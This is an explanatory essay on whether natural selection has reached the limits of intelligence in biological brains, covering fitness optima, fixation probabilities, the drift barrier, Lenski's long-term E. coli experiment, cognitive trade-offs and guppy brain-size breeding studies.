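# Whether natural selection has reached the limits of intelligence in biological brains

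## What would it mean for brains to have reached a limit?

Researchers disagree about how much further evolution could take human intelligence, and much of the answer depends on what one means by a limit. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", because the drawbacks of the wiring in a much larger brain would outweigh the benefits of its extra cells. The artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, finds no sign that improvement slowed as human ancestors evolved. Both could be right, since improvement can continue without slowing until shortly before it reaches a limit.

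### The human brain in figures

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or 2% of the body, but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. In newborns the share is 65%. These figures come from the Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*. Hofman puts the brain's power use at about 15 watts, though 20 watts is also a common round figure. A fifth of the 80 to 100 watts that a resting adult uses is 16 to 20 watts. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send electrical pulses to one another along thin fibres called axons. Hofman gives the traditional round figure of about 100 billion neurons, but cell counts since 2009 put the number nearer 86 billion.

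Cells have existed for at least 3.5 billion years, and neurons for about 600 million. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 to 8 million years ago, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* (2022). Most of the growth of the human brain came later. *Messing with the mind* (2014) puts braincase volume at about 450 millilitres some 3 million years ago and about 1,350 millilitres today, while Hofman dates the start of this threefold growth to about 2.5 million years ago. Bodies also grew over this period, so the brain grew less than threefold relative to the body. On either date, the tripling happened within the last half of one per cent of the time that neurons have existed.

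### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect how many offspring survive. Over generations, gene variants that raise that number become more common and those that lower it become rarer. The fitness of a trait or gene variant is the expected number of surviving offspring its bearers have, relative to others. The selection coefficient, s, measures the size of an advantage, so bearers of a variant with s = 0.01 have 1% more surviving offspring on average. A variant has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

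Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal raise more offspring. A cleverer animal that raises no more young than its neighbours is no fitter, and it is less fit if it also needs more food and matures later.

### Four different limits

The claim that brains have reached a limit can therefore mean at least four things:

- The fitness optimum is the level of intelligence at which a little more would cost as much fitness as it brings.
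- The best reachable design is the most intelligent brain that selection could arrive at from existing brains by small steps, supposing that conditions rewarded intelligence all the way.
- The physical limit of neural tissue is the best that any arrangement of neurons could do, whether or not small steps lead to it.
- The physical limit of any mind is the best that any physical system could do, whatever its material.

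Each limit in this order is at least as high as the one before it, and the gaps between them may be small or enormous. A brain at its fitness optimum might still be far below the physical limit of neural tissue, beyond which evolution could not improve it by any route.

Hofman's claim falls somewhere between the best reachable design and the physical limit of neural tissue. He allows that evolution might produce new brain structures, but sees no way for brains to improve gradually within the existing layout, even though the same review estimates that capacity would peak at two to three times the present brain size. Yudkowsky's evidence concerns how intelligence has increased so far and doesn't bear directly on the best that neurons could do.

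### Why selection can stop far below what is possible

A simple calculation shows how far apart the fitness optimum and the physical limit can be. Let x be intelligence in arbitrary units, and suppose neurons could physically reach x = 100. Let the offspring gained from intelligence be B(x) = 12√x, a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. Let the offspring lost be C(x) = x, because each unit of intelligence takes the same extra food and growing time. Fitness then depends on B(x) − C(x).

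| Intelligence (x) | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost | Slope of the benefit curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 16 | 32 | 1.50 |
| 25 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 1.20 |
| 36 | 72 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 84 | 49 | 35 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.60 |

The slope of the benefit curve is 6/√x and the slope of the cost curve is always 1, so the two are equal at x = 36. Below that level, a little more intelligence gains more offspring than it loses, so selection pushes intelligence up. Above it the loss is greater, and selection pushes intelligence back down. The population settles near 36, even though benefits are still rising there and its neurons could reach 100. The numbers are invented, but the slopes match at the optimum for any pair of smooth curves whose best point lies short of the physical limit.

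The optimum also moves when circumstances change. If food becomes easier to get and each unit costs 0.75 instead of 1, the slopes meet at x = 64, with no change in what neurons can do. If the cost falls to 0.5, they would meet at 144, which is out of reach, so physical limits would set the level. A long period without change is therefore weak evidence of a physical barrier, because a species may have lived under the same costs and benefits throughout.

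Nothing special happens to the neurons at 36 in this example. In the Scientific American article, Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, takes a similar view of real brains. He doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

Biologists can measure such curves in bacteria. *Benefit and cost of a protein* (Kushwaha, Liebermeister and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which researchers put the gene for one protein under outside control, set the protein at a series of levels and measured how fast the cells grew. Growth was fastest at an intermediate level, because too little of the protein left its job undone and too much used up material and space that other proteins needed. With its natural amount of ATP synthase, the enzyme that produces the cell's main energy carrier, the bacterium *E. coli* grew within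 10% of its best achievable rate in 23 of 27 growth conditions. In yeast, some but not all proteins are naturally at the level that gives the fastest growth.

These experiments make it plausible that selection can bring a trait close to its optimum, at least in fast-breeding microbes. Nobody can vary human intelligence in the same way and measure the effect on reproduction, so any claim that it sits at a fitness optimum has to rest on indirect evidence. The curve is also nearly flat at the top. In the table, moving from 36 to 25 or to 49 loses only one unit out of 36, so selection is weak near the optimum and a population need not sit exactly on it.

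### Small steps and local optima

Selection acts only on existing variants, so it cannot keep a harmful change just because the change would become useful ten steps later. In the 1930s, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the consequence as a landscape in which each point is a genetic make-up and its height is fitness. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this idea. A population under selection moves uphill, and it may stop on a low peak even though a higher one stands across a valley. This low peak is a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, although a very different design would be better.

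Two genes are enough to keep a population at a local fitness peak. Suppose that the present forms give a fitness of 1.00, that changing either gene alone lowers it to 0.98, and that changing both raises it to 1.05. A population that acquires one change at a time loses fitness whichever gene changes first, so selection tends to keep it at 1.00. Chance fluctuations can sometimes carry a population through the less fit intermediate stage, and a change of environment can remove the disadvantage of that stage.

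Yudkowsky gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design that selection almost never finds. Wheels are efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, but they have evolved only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are rare. If better brains also have few useful intermediate forms, existing brains could be stuck well below the physical limit of neural tissue.

Laboratory work gives some reason to doubt that populations get stuck so easily. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment that measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of a single *E. coli* enzyme involved in antibiotic resistance. The fitness landscape had many local peaks, yet many uphill routes led to the highest one without crossing a deep valley. Because so many changes are possible at each point, a population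 that is blocked on one route can often take another.

A brain is a much harder case than an enzyme because its genes take effect through the long process of building an embryo. Li and colleagues report that the limited evidence on the gene networks that control development suggests their evolution is much more tightly constrained. They also warn that an evolutionary route open in a laboratory culture may be closed in nature. The enzyme result therefore weakens the general argument that selection must get trapped, but it doesn't show how often selection gets trapped when it acts on brains.

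### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

In a trade-off, improving one trait worsens another. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (2013) gives the example of speed and endurance in lizards. Axons in the brain have a trade-off between speed and energy use. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its pulses only about 40% faster, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian in Scientific American.

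If the thin axon has a speed of 1 and an energy use of 1, the thick axon has a speed of 1.4 and an energy use of 2, so neither is better on both measures. An axon with a speed of 1 and an energy use of 2 would be wasteful, because the thin axon is just as fast and uses half the energy. The Pareto front is the set of designs left after removing all the wasteful ones, in which nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* (2022) applies the idea to whole neurons, with low energy use at one end of the front and powerful computation at the other.

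A species' position on the front depends on how much each kind of performance affects reproductive success. A brain could lie exactly on the front, wasting nothing, and still be far less intelligent than another brain on the same front. Evidence that neurons are efficient is therefore evidence against easy gains in intelligence, but intelligence might still rise if a species used more energy, grew more slowly or bred later.

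### What "intelligence" refers to

Psychologists who compare people start from test scores. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others, and summed up the pattern in a single statistical factor, g. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) points out that g describes the sample of people who took the tests and does not measure how general any one mind is. Researchers also cannot properly compare ability scores estimated from one population with scores from another, even on the same tests. Test makers set the average IQ at 100, so if everyone became more able by the same amount, the average on a newly scaled test would still be 100.

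Animals show a similar pattern. In mice, one factor accounts for 38 to 43% of the variation in performance across a set of learning tasks, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024), and most bird species tested give comparable results. But these results, too, describe differences between members of one species. The causes may also differ from those in humans, since *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) raises the possibility that animals rely more on learned associations in such tests, and humans more on rules.

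People who call humans more intelligent than chimpanzees are usually thinking of abilities such as language and reasoning about what others believe. Ranking the remaining species by intelligence is hard. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, conclude that the intelligence of nonhuman vertebrates does not differ in kind, and that apparent differences in kind come from failing to account for testing conditions.

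Comparisons that include machines need a definition of intelligence that does not depend on a species or a population. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human and artificial intelligence in matching terms, as the greatest capacity to achieve a new goal. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes between comparing human intelligence with that of other animals and placing it on an absolute scale that runs from zero to what is physically possible. Humans rank first among animals, but that ranking does not indicate where they fall on the absolute scale.

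Evidence from one of these comparisons can mislead in another. The gene variants that make one person score higher than another act within the human brain's design, and need not be the ones that made it different from a chimpanzee's. A machine that outperformed people would show that human intelligence is below the physical limit for any mind, but it would not show how much better neurons could do, because machines have no childhood and do not have to reproduce. The choice of task also matters. Yudkowsky points out that people are hopeless at multiplying whole numbers compared with a pocket calculator, even though a brain performs a huge number of operations every second. Human ancestors had no use for long multiplication, and very little of the brain's computing power is available for it.

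## How fast can natural selection improve a brain?

A brain may fall short of the best reachable design because selection has had too little time. How much time it needs depends on where the improvement comes from. A new mutation has to arise, avoid being lost while it is still rare, and spread through the whole population, which takes tens of thousands of years in a species that breeds as slowly as humans. Selection on gene variants that are already common can shift the average of a trait within a few centuries.

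### One helpful mutation

A mutation is a change in DNA, and each new one starts in a single individual. Even helpful mutations usually disappear soon, because their first few carriers happen to die young or pass on the other copy of the gene. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out that a mutation with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading to every member of a large population. A mutation that gives 3% more surviving offspring therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading that far.

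Haldane's formula follows from a short argument. Let p be the chance that the descendants of one copy of a variant never die out, and suppose that each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, with an average of 1 + s. The line dies out only if the lines of all those copies die out. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent chance events, then 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p), and for small s, p is close to 2s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a single new variant in a population of 250,000 until it took over or died out, 200,000 times for each value of s. The results matched Haldane's formula when s was small.

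A variant that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach fixation, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. While the variant is rare, its numbers grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so it needs roughly ln(N)/s generations to become common. The old variant then takes about as long to disappear. For Yudkowsky's example of a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the formula gives 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years a generation, this is about 22,000 years.

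| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation (N = 500,000) | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |

Population size makes little difference to these times, because they grow only with its logarithm. With 100,000 individuals instead of 500,000, the average time falls from 875 generations to 768. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* shows that the time can vary a good deal by chance, even in very large populations. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, add that the simple link between s and fixation time does not hold when population size changes or individuals don't mate at random.

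The mutation also has to occur before it can spread. In his essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky uses an error rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. A population of 500,000 people has a million copies of each gene, so a change at one particular letter appears about once in 100 generations. If 6% of these mutations survive, it takes about 17 of them on average for one to survive, which means a wait of some 1,700 generations, or 42,000 years. This is about twice as long as the mutation then takes to spread. The wait is shorter if many different mutations would bring the same improvement.

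### The drift barrier

Gene variants also become more or less common by chance, a process called genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that the share of heads tends to be further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. When a variant's advantage is small enough, drift affects its frequency more than selection does. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued that this limits how far selection can refine any trait, and biologists now call that limit the drift barrier.

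The barrier is an advantage of roughly 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. Geneticists commonly estimate a long-term Ne of about 10,000 for humans, far below the actual number of people, partly because the population was much smaller for most of human history. That puts the barrier at about 1/20,000, or 0.005%. A variant at the barrier gives its carriers one extra surviving child for every 20,000 that people without it raise.

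The geneticist Motoo Kimura found a formula for the chance of fixation under both selection and drift, which University of Utah's *Adaptive fixations* (2024) sets out. For a single new copy in an idealised population of size Ne, the chance is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)). With Ne = 10,000, the formula gives the following values.

| Effect on fitness (s) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a variant that has no effect |
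|---|---|---|
| −0.0005% | 1 in 22,100 | 0.9 times |
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| 0.0005% | 1 in 18,100 | 1.1 times |
| 0.005% | 1 in 8,600 | 2.3 times |
| 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times |
| 1% | 1 in 50 | 400 times |

An improvement of 0.0005% is hardly more likely to spread than an equally small defect, and such defects build up as part of the mutation load. The change from drift to selection is gradual, so any threshold between them is approximate. *GTDrift*, for example, uses 1/Ne instead of 1/(2Ne), but doubling the threshold makes little difference here.

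The best evidence for the barrier comes from mutation rates. Since most mutations that matter are harmful, selection should keep lowering the mutation rate until the benefit of a further reduction is smaller than the barrier. Species with large populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates per DNA letter are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, as expected, though it is less clear that the theory explains differences among mammals. Larger animals tend to have smaller effective populations. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* reports that effective population size scales with body mass to the power −0.2, so an animal species with 10,000 times the body mass of another would have about a sixth of its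 effective population size.

Large brains belong mostly to large animals, so selection has plausibly tuned their finest details less closely than those of a bacterium. But the barrier is too low to block big improvements. A mutation that made its carriers clever enough to raise 1% more children would have an advantage 200 times the barrier. Selection can't assemble a design that depends on thousands of separate adjustments if each one increases the number of children by less than 0.005%.

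A small Ne has a second effect, which may matter more for brains. As *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) explains, when Ne is smaller than the head count N, a beneficial mutation's chance of fixation falls from 2s to 2s × Ne/N. For 500,000 people with an Ne of 10,000, the 6% in Yudkowsky's example becomes 0.12%, and the wait for one particular mutation to succeed grows from 1,700 generations to 83,000, or about 2 million years. If a thousand different mutations each gave the same advantage, one would succeed about every 83 generations. Nobody knows how many mutations would improve a human brain, so the possible speed of improvement is uncertain by a very large factor.

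Yudkowsky uses the same mathematics to argue that further improvements to the brain kept bringing human ancestors substantial gains in fitness. If those gains had dwindled to almost nothing, the mutations would rarely have spread and brain evolution would have nearly stopped, but brains went on changing. The inference is sound for fitness but weaker for intelligence because, as he points out, being very slightly cleverer can bring many more offspring if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate.

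### Improvements that depend on one another

Many helpful mutations can spread at once if each is useful on its own. In species that reproduce sexually, offspring can combine mutations that arose in different families. Ten independent mutations, each giving a 3% advantage, could all spread in little more than the 875 generations that one takes.

Selection is much slower when one mutation is useful only in combination with another. In the example from *Evolutions Are Stupid*, variant B gives a 5% advantage to individuals who also carry variant A, and none to anyone else. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, compared with 5% and 10% once everyone has A. So B is unlikely to spread until A is common. A chain of ten such mutations, each worth 3% once the one before it is in place, would take up to 8,750 generations, or about 220,000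 years, plus the time each mutation takes to arise. The steps can overlap somewhat, since B already has half its full advantage when half the population carries A.

About 280,000 generations separate living humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, assuming 25 years per generation. At 1,000 generations per step, that allows at most a few hundred steps in any one chain, and far fewer if the waits between steps are long. Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain and not a new organ, even if selection on brains was intense. This explanation fits the anatomy, but the anatomy would look much the same if the ape brain had a design that was hard to improve, so the resemblance doesn't show which explanation is right.

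The slowest case is a fitness valley like the earlier two-gene example, in which each change alone lowers fitness by 2% but the two together raise it by 5%. With an Ne of 10,000, Kimura's formula gives a chance of less than one in 10^300 that drift will fix the first change. In an isolated group of ten, the chance is about one in 30, so drift can carry very small populations across the valley, but it would also fix many other harmful changes.

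The second change might also arise in one of the rare individuals who carry the first. In an idealised population of 500,000 people, selection would leave only about one copy of either harmful change at any time. At an error rate of one in 100 million, the pair would come together once in 100 million generations, and one pair in ten would then spread, so the process would take about a billion generations, or 25 billion years. A trillion microbes with the same rates would need about 1,000 generations. Both figures are for one pair of neighbouring DNA sites, and they shrink in proportion to the number of pairs that would work. Large microbial populations can therefore cross narrow valleys that would hold up large animals almost indefinitely.

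*The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (Whitehead, Wilke and colleagues, 2007) proposes a way round the problem for proteins. Cells occasionally make mistakes when they read a gene, so an individual with only one of two necessary mutations may produce a few protein molecules that have both changes. If the finished trait is valuable enough, those few molecules can give the first mutation an advantage before the second exists in the DNA. The mechanism works in the paper's population model. It is hard to see how it could help with a new brain layout, because a mistake in making a few molecules would not rewire an animal's brain.

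### When the variation already exists

These delays come from waiting for rare or new mutations. But individuals already differ in thousands of common variants, and selection can act on those differences immediately. Animal and plant breeders use the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to predict R, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by how many offspring each has, and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic effects that add together and pass from parent to child.

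Suppose that a trait has a heritability of 0.5 and that parents are on average 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. The next generation gains 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 standard deviations. At that rate, the trait rises by one standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ scale, in 20 generations, which for humans would take 500 years.

This is strong selection, since it means about 10% more surviving children for each standard deviation of the trait. With a 1% advantage per standard deviation, the same rise would take 200 generations, or 5,000 years. A single new mutation with a 3% advantage needs more than four times as long to spread.

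The average can move so fast because no variant has to spread to the whole population. Suppose that 1,000 genes affect the trait equally and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful variant, both at 50%. With a heritability of 0.5, the average rises by one standard deviation when the helpful variants go from 50% to just 51.6%. Under the stronger selection, each helpful copy has an advantage of about 0.3%, enough for this shift in 20 generations. The same variants would need thousands of generations to become universal. *Polygenic Adaptation to an Environmental Shift* simulated a population that adapted rapidly after conditions changed, but even variants with large effects typically took between N/2 and N generations to become universal, where N is the population size.

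The equation predicts change one generation at a time, and it holds only while heritable variation lasts. It also fails if the variants that raise the trait do harm in some other way, or if the people with the most children owe their high scores to their upbringing and not to their genes. These problems are manageable over a few dozen generations, but over thousands, new mutations have to replenish the variation, so the trait would rise more slowly.

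Slow selection can therefore explain why a new kind of brain has not evolved, but it does not explain well why average intelligence would stay the same when variation is available. Over 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations, an advantage of 1% per standard deviation of intelligence would raise a population's average by 20 standard deviations if the variation lasted. For the average to rise by less than one standard deviation, the net advantage would have to be below 0.05%. If the variation were spread over 1,000 genes, each helpful copy would then have an advantage of about 0.002%, which is below the drift barrier for an effective population size of 10,000.

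There are three likely reasons for such a small net advantage. Greater intelligence may have had drawbacks that reduced the number of offspring about as much as its benefits increased it. Its benefits may have been small to begin with. Or conditions may have kept changing, so that selection raised intelligence in some periods and lowered it in others. Even the human braincase, which tripled in size over some 100,000 generations, grew slowly compared with what the breeder's equation allows.

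### Lenski's bacteria

A stable average need not mean that selection has run out of improvements, and an experiment with bacteria shows how long improvements can continue. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with nearly identical *E. coli*. *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025) describes how every day since then, apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive and compare with their descendants. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment reached 82,500 generations in November 2025.

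Researchers measure fitness by putting two strains in the same flask and comparing how fast each grows. Early gains were large and later ones smaller, but *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) found that all nine populations it tested improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000. To test whether fitness was approaching a ceiling, the paper compared new measurements with two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations: a hyperbola that levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness, and a power law with no ceiling, in which fitness after t generations is (0.00515t + 1)^0.095. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The average gain, measured in more than 1,100 new competitions, was 5.1%.

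The exponent of 0.095 means that each doubling of the elapsed time adds only about 7% to fitness. On this curve, the bacteria would need about 90 million generations, 1,500 times as long as the first 60,000, to become twice as fit as they were at generation 60,000. *A Long Way Left Up Darwin's Mountain* (Zimmer, 2013) reports the team's estimate that after another million years, a cell would divide in 23 minutes instead of 55. Some bacteria already grow that fast under ideal conditions, so the forecast doesn't exceed any known physical limit.

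Fitness could fit a power law well and still have a ceiling. Boffi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, simulated bacteria whose fitness had a maximum, and found that the remaining distance to it also shrank along a power law. Their model could not reproduce a rise as slow as the one in Lenski's flasks, so it doesn't explain the real bacteria. Lenski's experiment rules out the ceiling that the hyperbola predicted, but a higher one could still exist.

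In another reanalysis, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) calculated fitness per generation and per daily cycle. Both measures showed the same long-term rise, although they ranked the populations differently. Higher fitness here means greater success in competition, but the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than the ancestor when grown alone, as *The stagnation paradox* points out.

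Three of the nine tested populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, and these three had the highest fitness, as one would expect if the supply of mutations limits the speed of improvement. One population had both the lowest fitness and the smallest recent gain, although it should have had the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues conclude that its earlier mutations had left it with fewer beneficial mutations available. In another population, after about 31,000 generations, some bacteria began to feed on citrate, which had been in the liquid from the start. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability by 60,000 generations. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* cites the experiment as a well-studied case of mutations that help only after earlier ones have occurred.

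The experiment weakens any argument that brains must be near a limit because their progress has slowed or because they have evolved under the same conditions for a long time. The bacteria have kept improving for 82,500 generations, which would take humans about 2 million years at 25 years per generation, in a far simpler environment than any human ancestor lived in. But they have advantages that large animals lack. Each flask holds millions of them, so mutations are plentiful and the drift barrier is much lower than in humans.

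Fitness also depends on more than intelligence. The bacteria became fitter in several ways at once. For example, they started growing as soon as they reached fresh liquid, while their ancestor took about an hour to start. Human fitness could similarly keep rising through better resistance to disease or better digestion of new foods, without any rise in intelligence.

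## If intelligence is useful, why has selection not produced more of it?

If cleverer people had reliably raised more children, selection on common gene variants could have increased average intelligence within a few thousand years. Something must usually have cancelled the advantage. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that trade-offs explain this. Increasing a mental ability does not always improve performance on the task it serves, and it can damage other abilities.

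Hills and Hertwig begin with mice that researchers engineered in 1999 to make more NMDA receptors, proteins that help neurons strengthen their connections during learning. The mice had better memories. The change seems small enough for an ordinary mutation to produce, but Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population that has it. If better memory were purely an advantage, selection should have spread such a mutation long ago.

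One possible hidden drawback of better memory is greater sensitivity to pain. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) point out that memory-enhanced mice nicknamed "Doogie" had this sensitivity, which they think would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. That is plausible, but a laboratory pain test doesn't measure how many young such a mouse would raise outdoors.

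### Too much focus

Many tasks involve deciding when to stop one thing and try another. In a simple model by Hills and Hertwig, someone who attends to one goal for t seconds gains a payoff of 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off. Switching to a new goal takes 5 seconds, so the payoff per second is (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5).

| Seconds before switching | Payoff from the goal | Payoff per second |
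|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.067 |

The best time to switch goals is when the current goal's yield per second falls to the long-run average, which here happens after about 2.9 seconds. Performance rises up to that point and then falls, in an upside-down U. If a drug doubles the time people spend on each goal, someone who used to switch after 1 second improves from 0.075 to 0.100, while someone who was already switching at the best time drops from 0.104 to 0.090.

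Drug trials show a similar pattern. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association puzzle and made high scorers do worse. Some of this may be a statistical illusion, because when researchers sort people by a single test score, some of the high scorers were lucky that day and will tend to do worse next time with or without a drug.

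Even if the pattern is real, it sets no ceiling on intelligence. The model describes how long to persist, and a mind that extracted payoffs twice as fast would do better at every switching time. Doubling the extraction rate in the formula from 0.6 to 1.2 raises the best achievable payoff per second by 25%, to 0.130. The upside-down U explains why selection has not made people endlessly focused, but it does not explain why selection has not made them think faster.

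### Gains in one ability, losses in another

Hills and Hertwig's other argument concerns abilities that compete for the same resources. If a brain splits 100 units of energy evenly between two abilities, and performance in each is the square root of its share, each ability scores 7.07. Moving ten units from one to the other lowers the first score by 0.75 and raises the second by 0.67, so the loss is bigger than the gain. Hills and Hertwig argue that any trait that selection has brought into balance will show this asymmetry.

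The reasoning is sound for a brain already in balance, but it can't show that human brains are in balance. If the split were 30 to 70, moving ten units to the ability with 30 would gain more than it lost. The asymmetry also depends on a fixed budget. With 120 units instead of 100, both abilities could rise to 7.75.

Their evidence for such trade-offs in people is suggestive. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who found faces hard to recognise because he noticed every change of expression. Shereshevskii was a single case, and savants, who have spectacular skills in one area and severe difficulties in others, are very unusual people. People with a large working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are supposed to ignore, but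 this is close to what good concentration means.

The general factor g seems to be evidence against a trade-off between abilities, because abilities that competed strongly might be expected to vary in opposite directions instead of rising and falling together. It does not rule out a trade-off, because people may also differ in their total resources. Richer households tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though each has to divide its money between them. But g does suggest that a brain can be better at many things at once, and that some people's brains already are.

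### The argument from inherited disease

The most dramatic trade-off that Hills and Hertwig describe is also the least well established. Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed in 2006 that selection had raised intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews in medieval Europe, many of whom worked in finance and trade, and that several inherited diseases became common as a side effect. In Gaucher and Tay-Sachs diseases, people with two faulty copies of a gene accumulate fatty substances called sphingolipids in their cells. In laboratory experiments, extra sphingolipids can make neurons grow more branches. Cochran and colleagues therefore predict that carriers, who have only one faulty copy, score about 5 IQ points higher than other people.

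The evidence for this is indirect, as Cochran and colleagues say, although Hills and Hertwig treat the case as established. Cochran's team had no test scores for Gaucher carriers, only the occupations of 302 Gaucher patients in Israel. Of the 255 who were neither students nor retired, 37 were engineers or scientists, compared with an expected six. Differences in average scores between groups don't prove selection either, because schooling and living conditions also affect scores.

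The patients are a poor guide to carriers because they have two faulty copies of the gene rather than one. They may not even be typical of people with two. *Gaucher disease protects against tuberculosis* gives a rate of one in 800 births among Ashkenazi Jews. At that rate, two million Ashkenazi Israelis would include about 2,500 such people, so a list of 302 patients probably misses most of them. Many people with the disease have mild symptoms, and educated people may be more likely to get a diagnosis.

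Nobody appears to have tested the 5-point prediction directly. The nearest large study, *Reproductive and cognitive phenotypes in carriers of recessive pathogenic variants* (Fridman, Khazeeva and colleagues, 2025), examined 378,751 people of European descent for harmful variants in 1,929 genes that cause disease when both copies are faulty. Carriers of variants in genes linked to intellectual disability had less education on average. The result covers many genes together, so the sphingolipid genes could still be an exception.

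The diseases may also have become common for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *Glycosphingolipids and Infection* discusses chance effects in a small founding population, which it calls unlikely, and the possibility that carriers resisted infections such as tuberculosis. *Gaucher disease protects against tuberculosis* weakens the second explanation, because only zebrafish with two faulty copies of the gene resisted the bacteria in its experiments, and carriers have only one. Because we don't know why these diseases became common, we can't use them to measure the drawbacks of higher intelligence.

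### Breeding animals for better brains

Breeding experiments are better evidence, because researchers can select for a larger brain or faster learning and then see what else changes. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, did this with guppies, a small tropical fish. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, a later study of the same fish, describes the method. The researchers began with three populations of 75 breeding pairs. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two broods. They then weighed the parents' brains, adjusted the weights for body length, and bred from the offspring of the top 25% of pairs and, separately, the bottom 25%. This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained lines.

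After only two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines. To test learning, the researchers showed females cards with two or four symbols and put food beside only one of the numbers. They then took the food away and recorded which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better. But large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, and the females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks.

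The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had measured learning. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, for example, or might have preferred one number of symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that large-brained females were no keener to eat in a separate experiment, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference. These are reasonable answers, though both rely on fish other than those that took the learning test.

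Later tests gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when a female was waiting at the end. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reported that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But when researchers in that study repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward, brain size did not predict how seventh-generation females learned.

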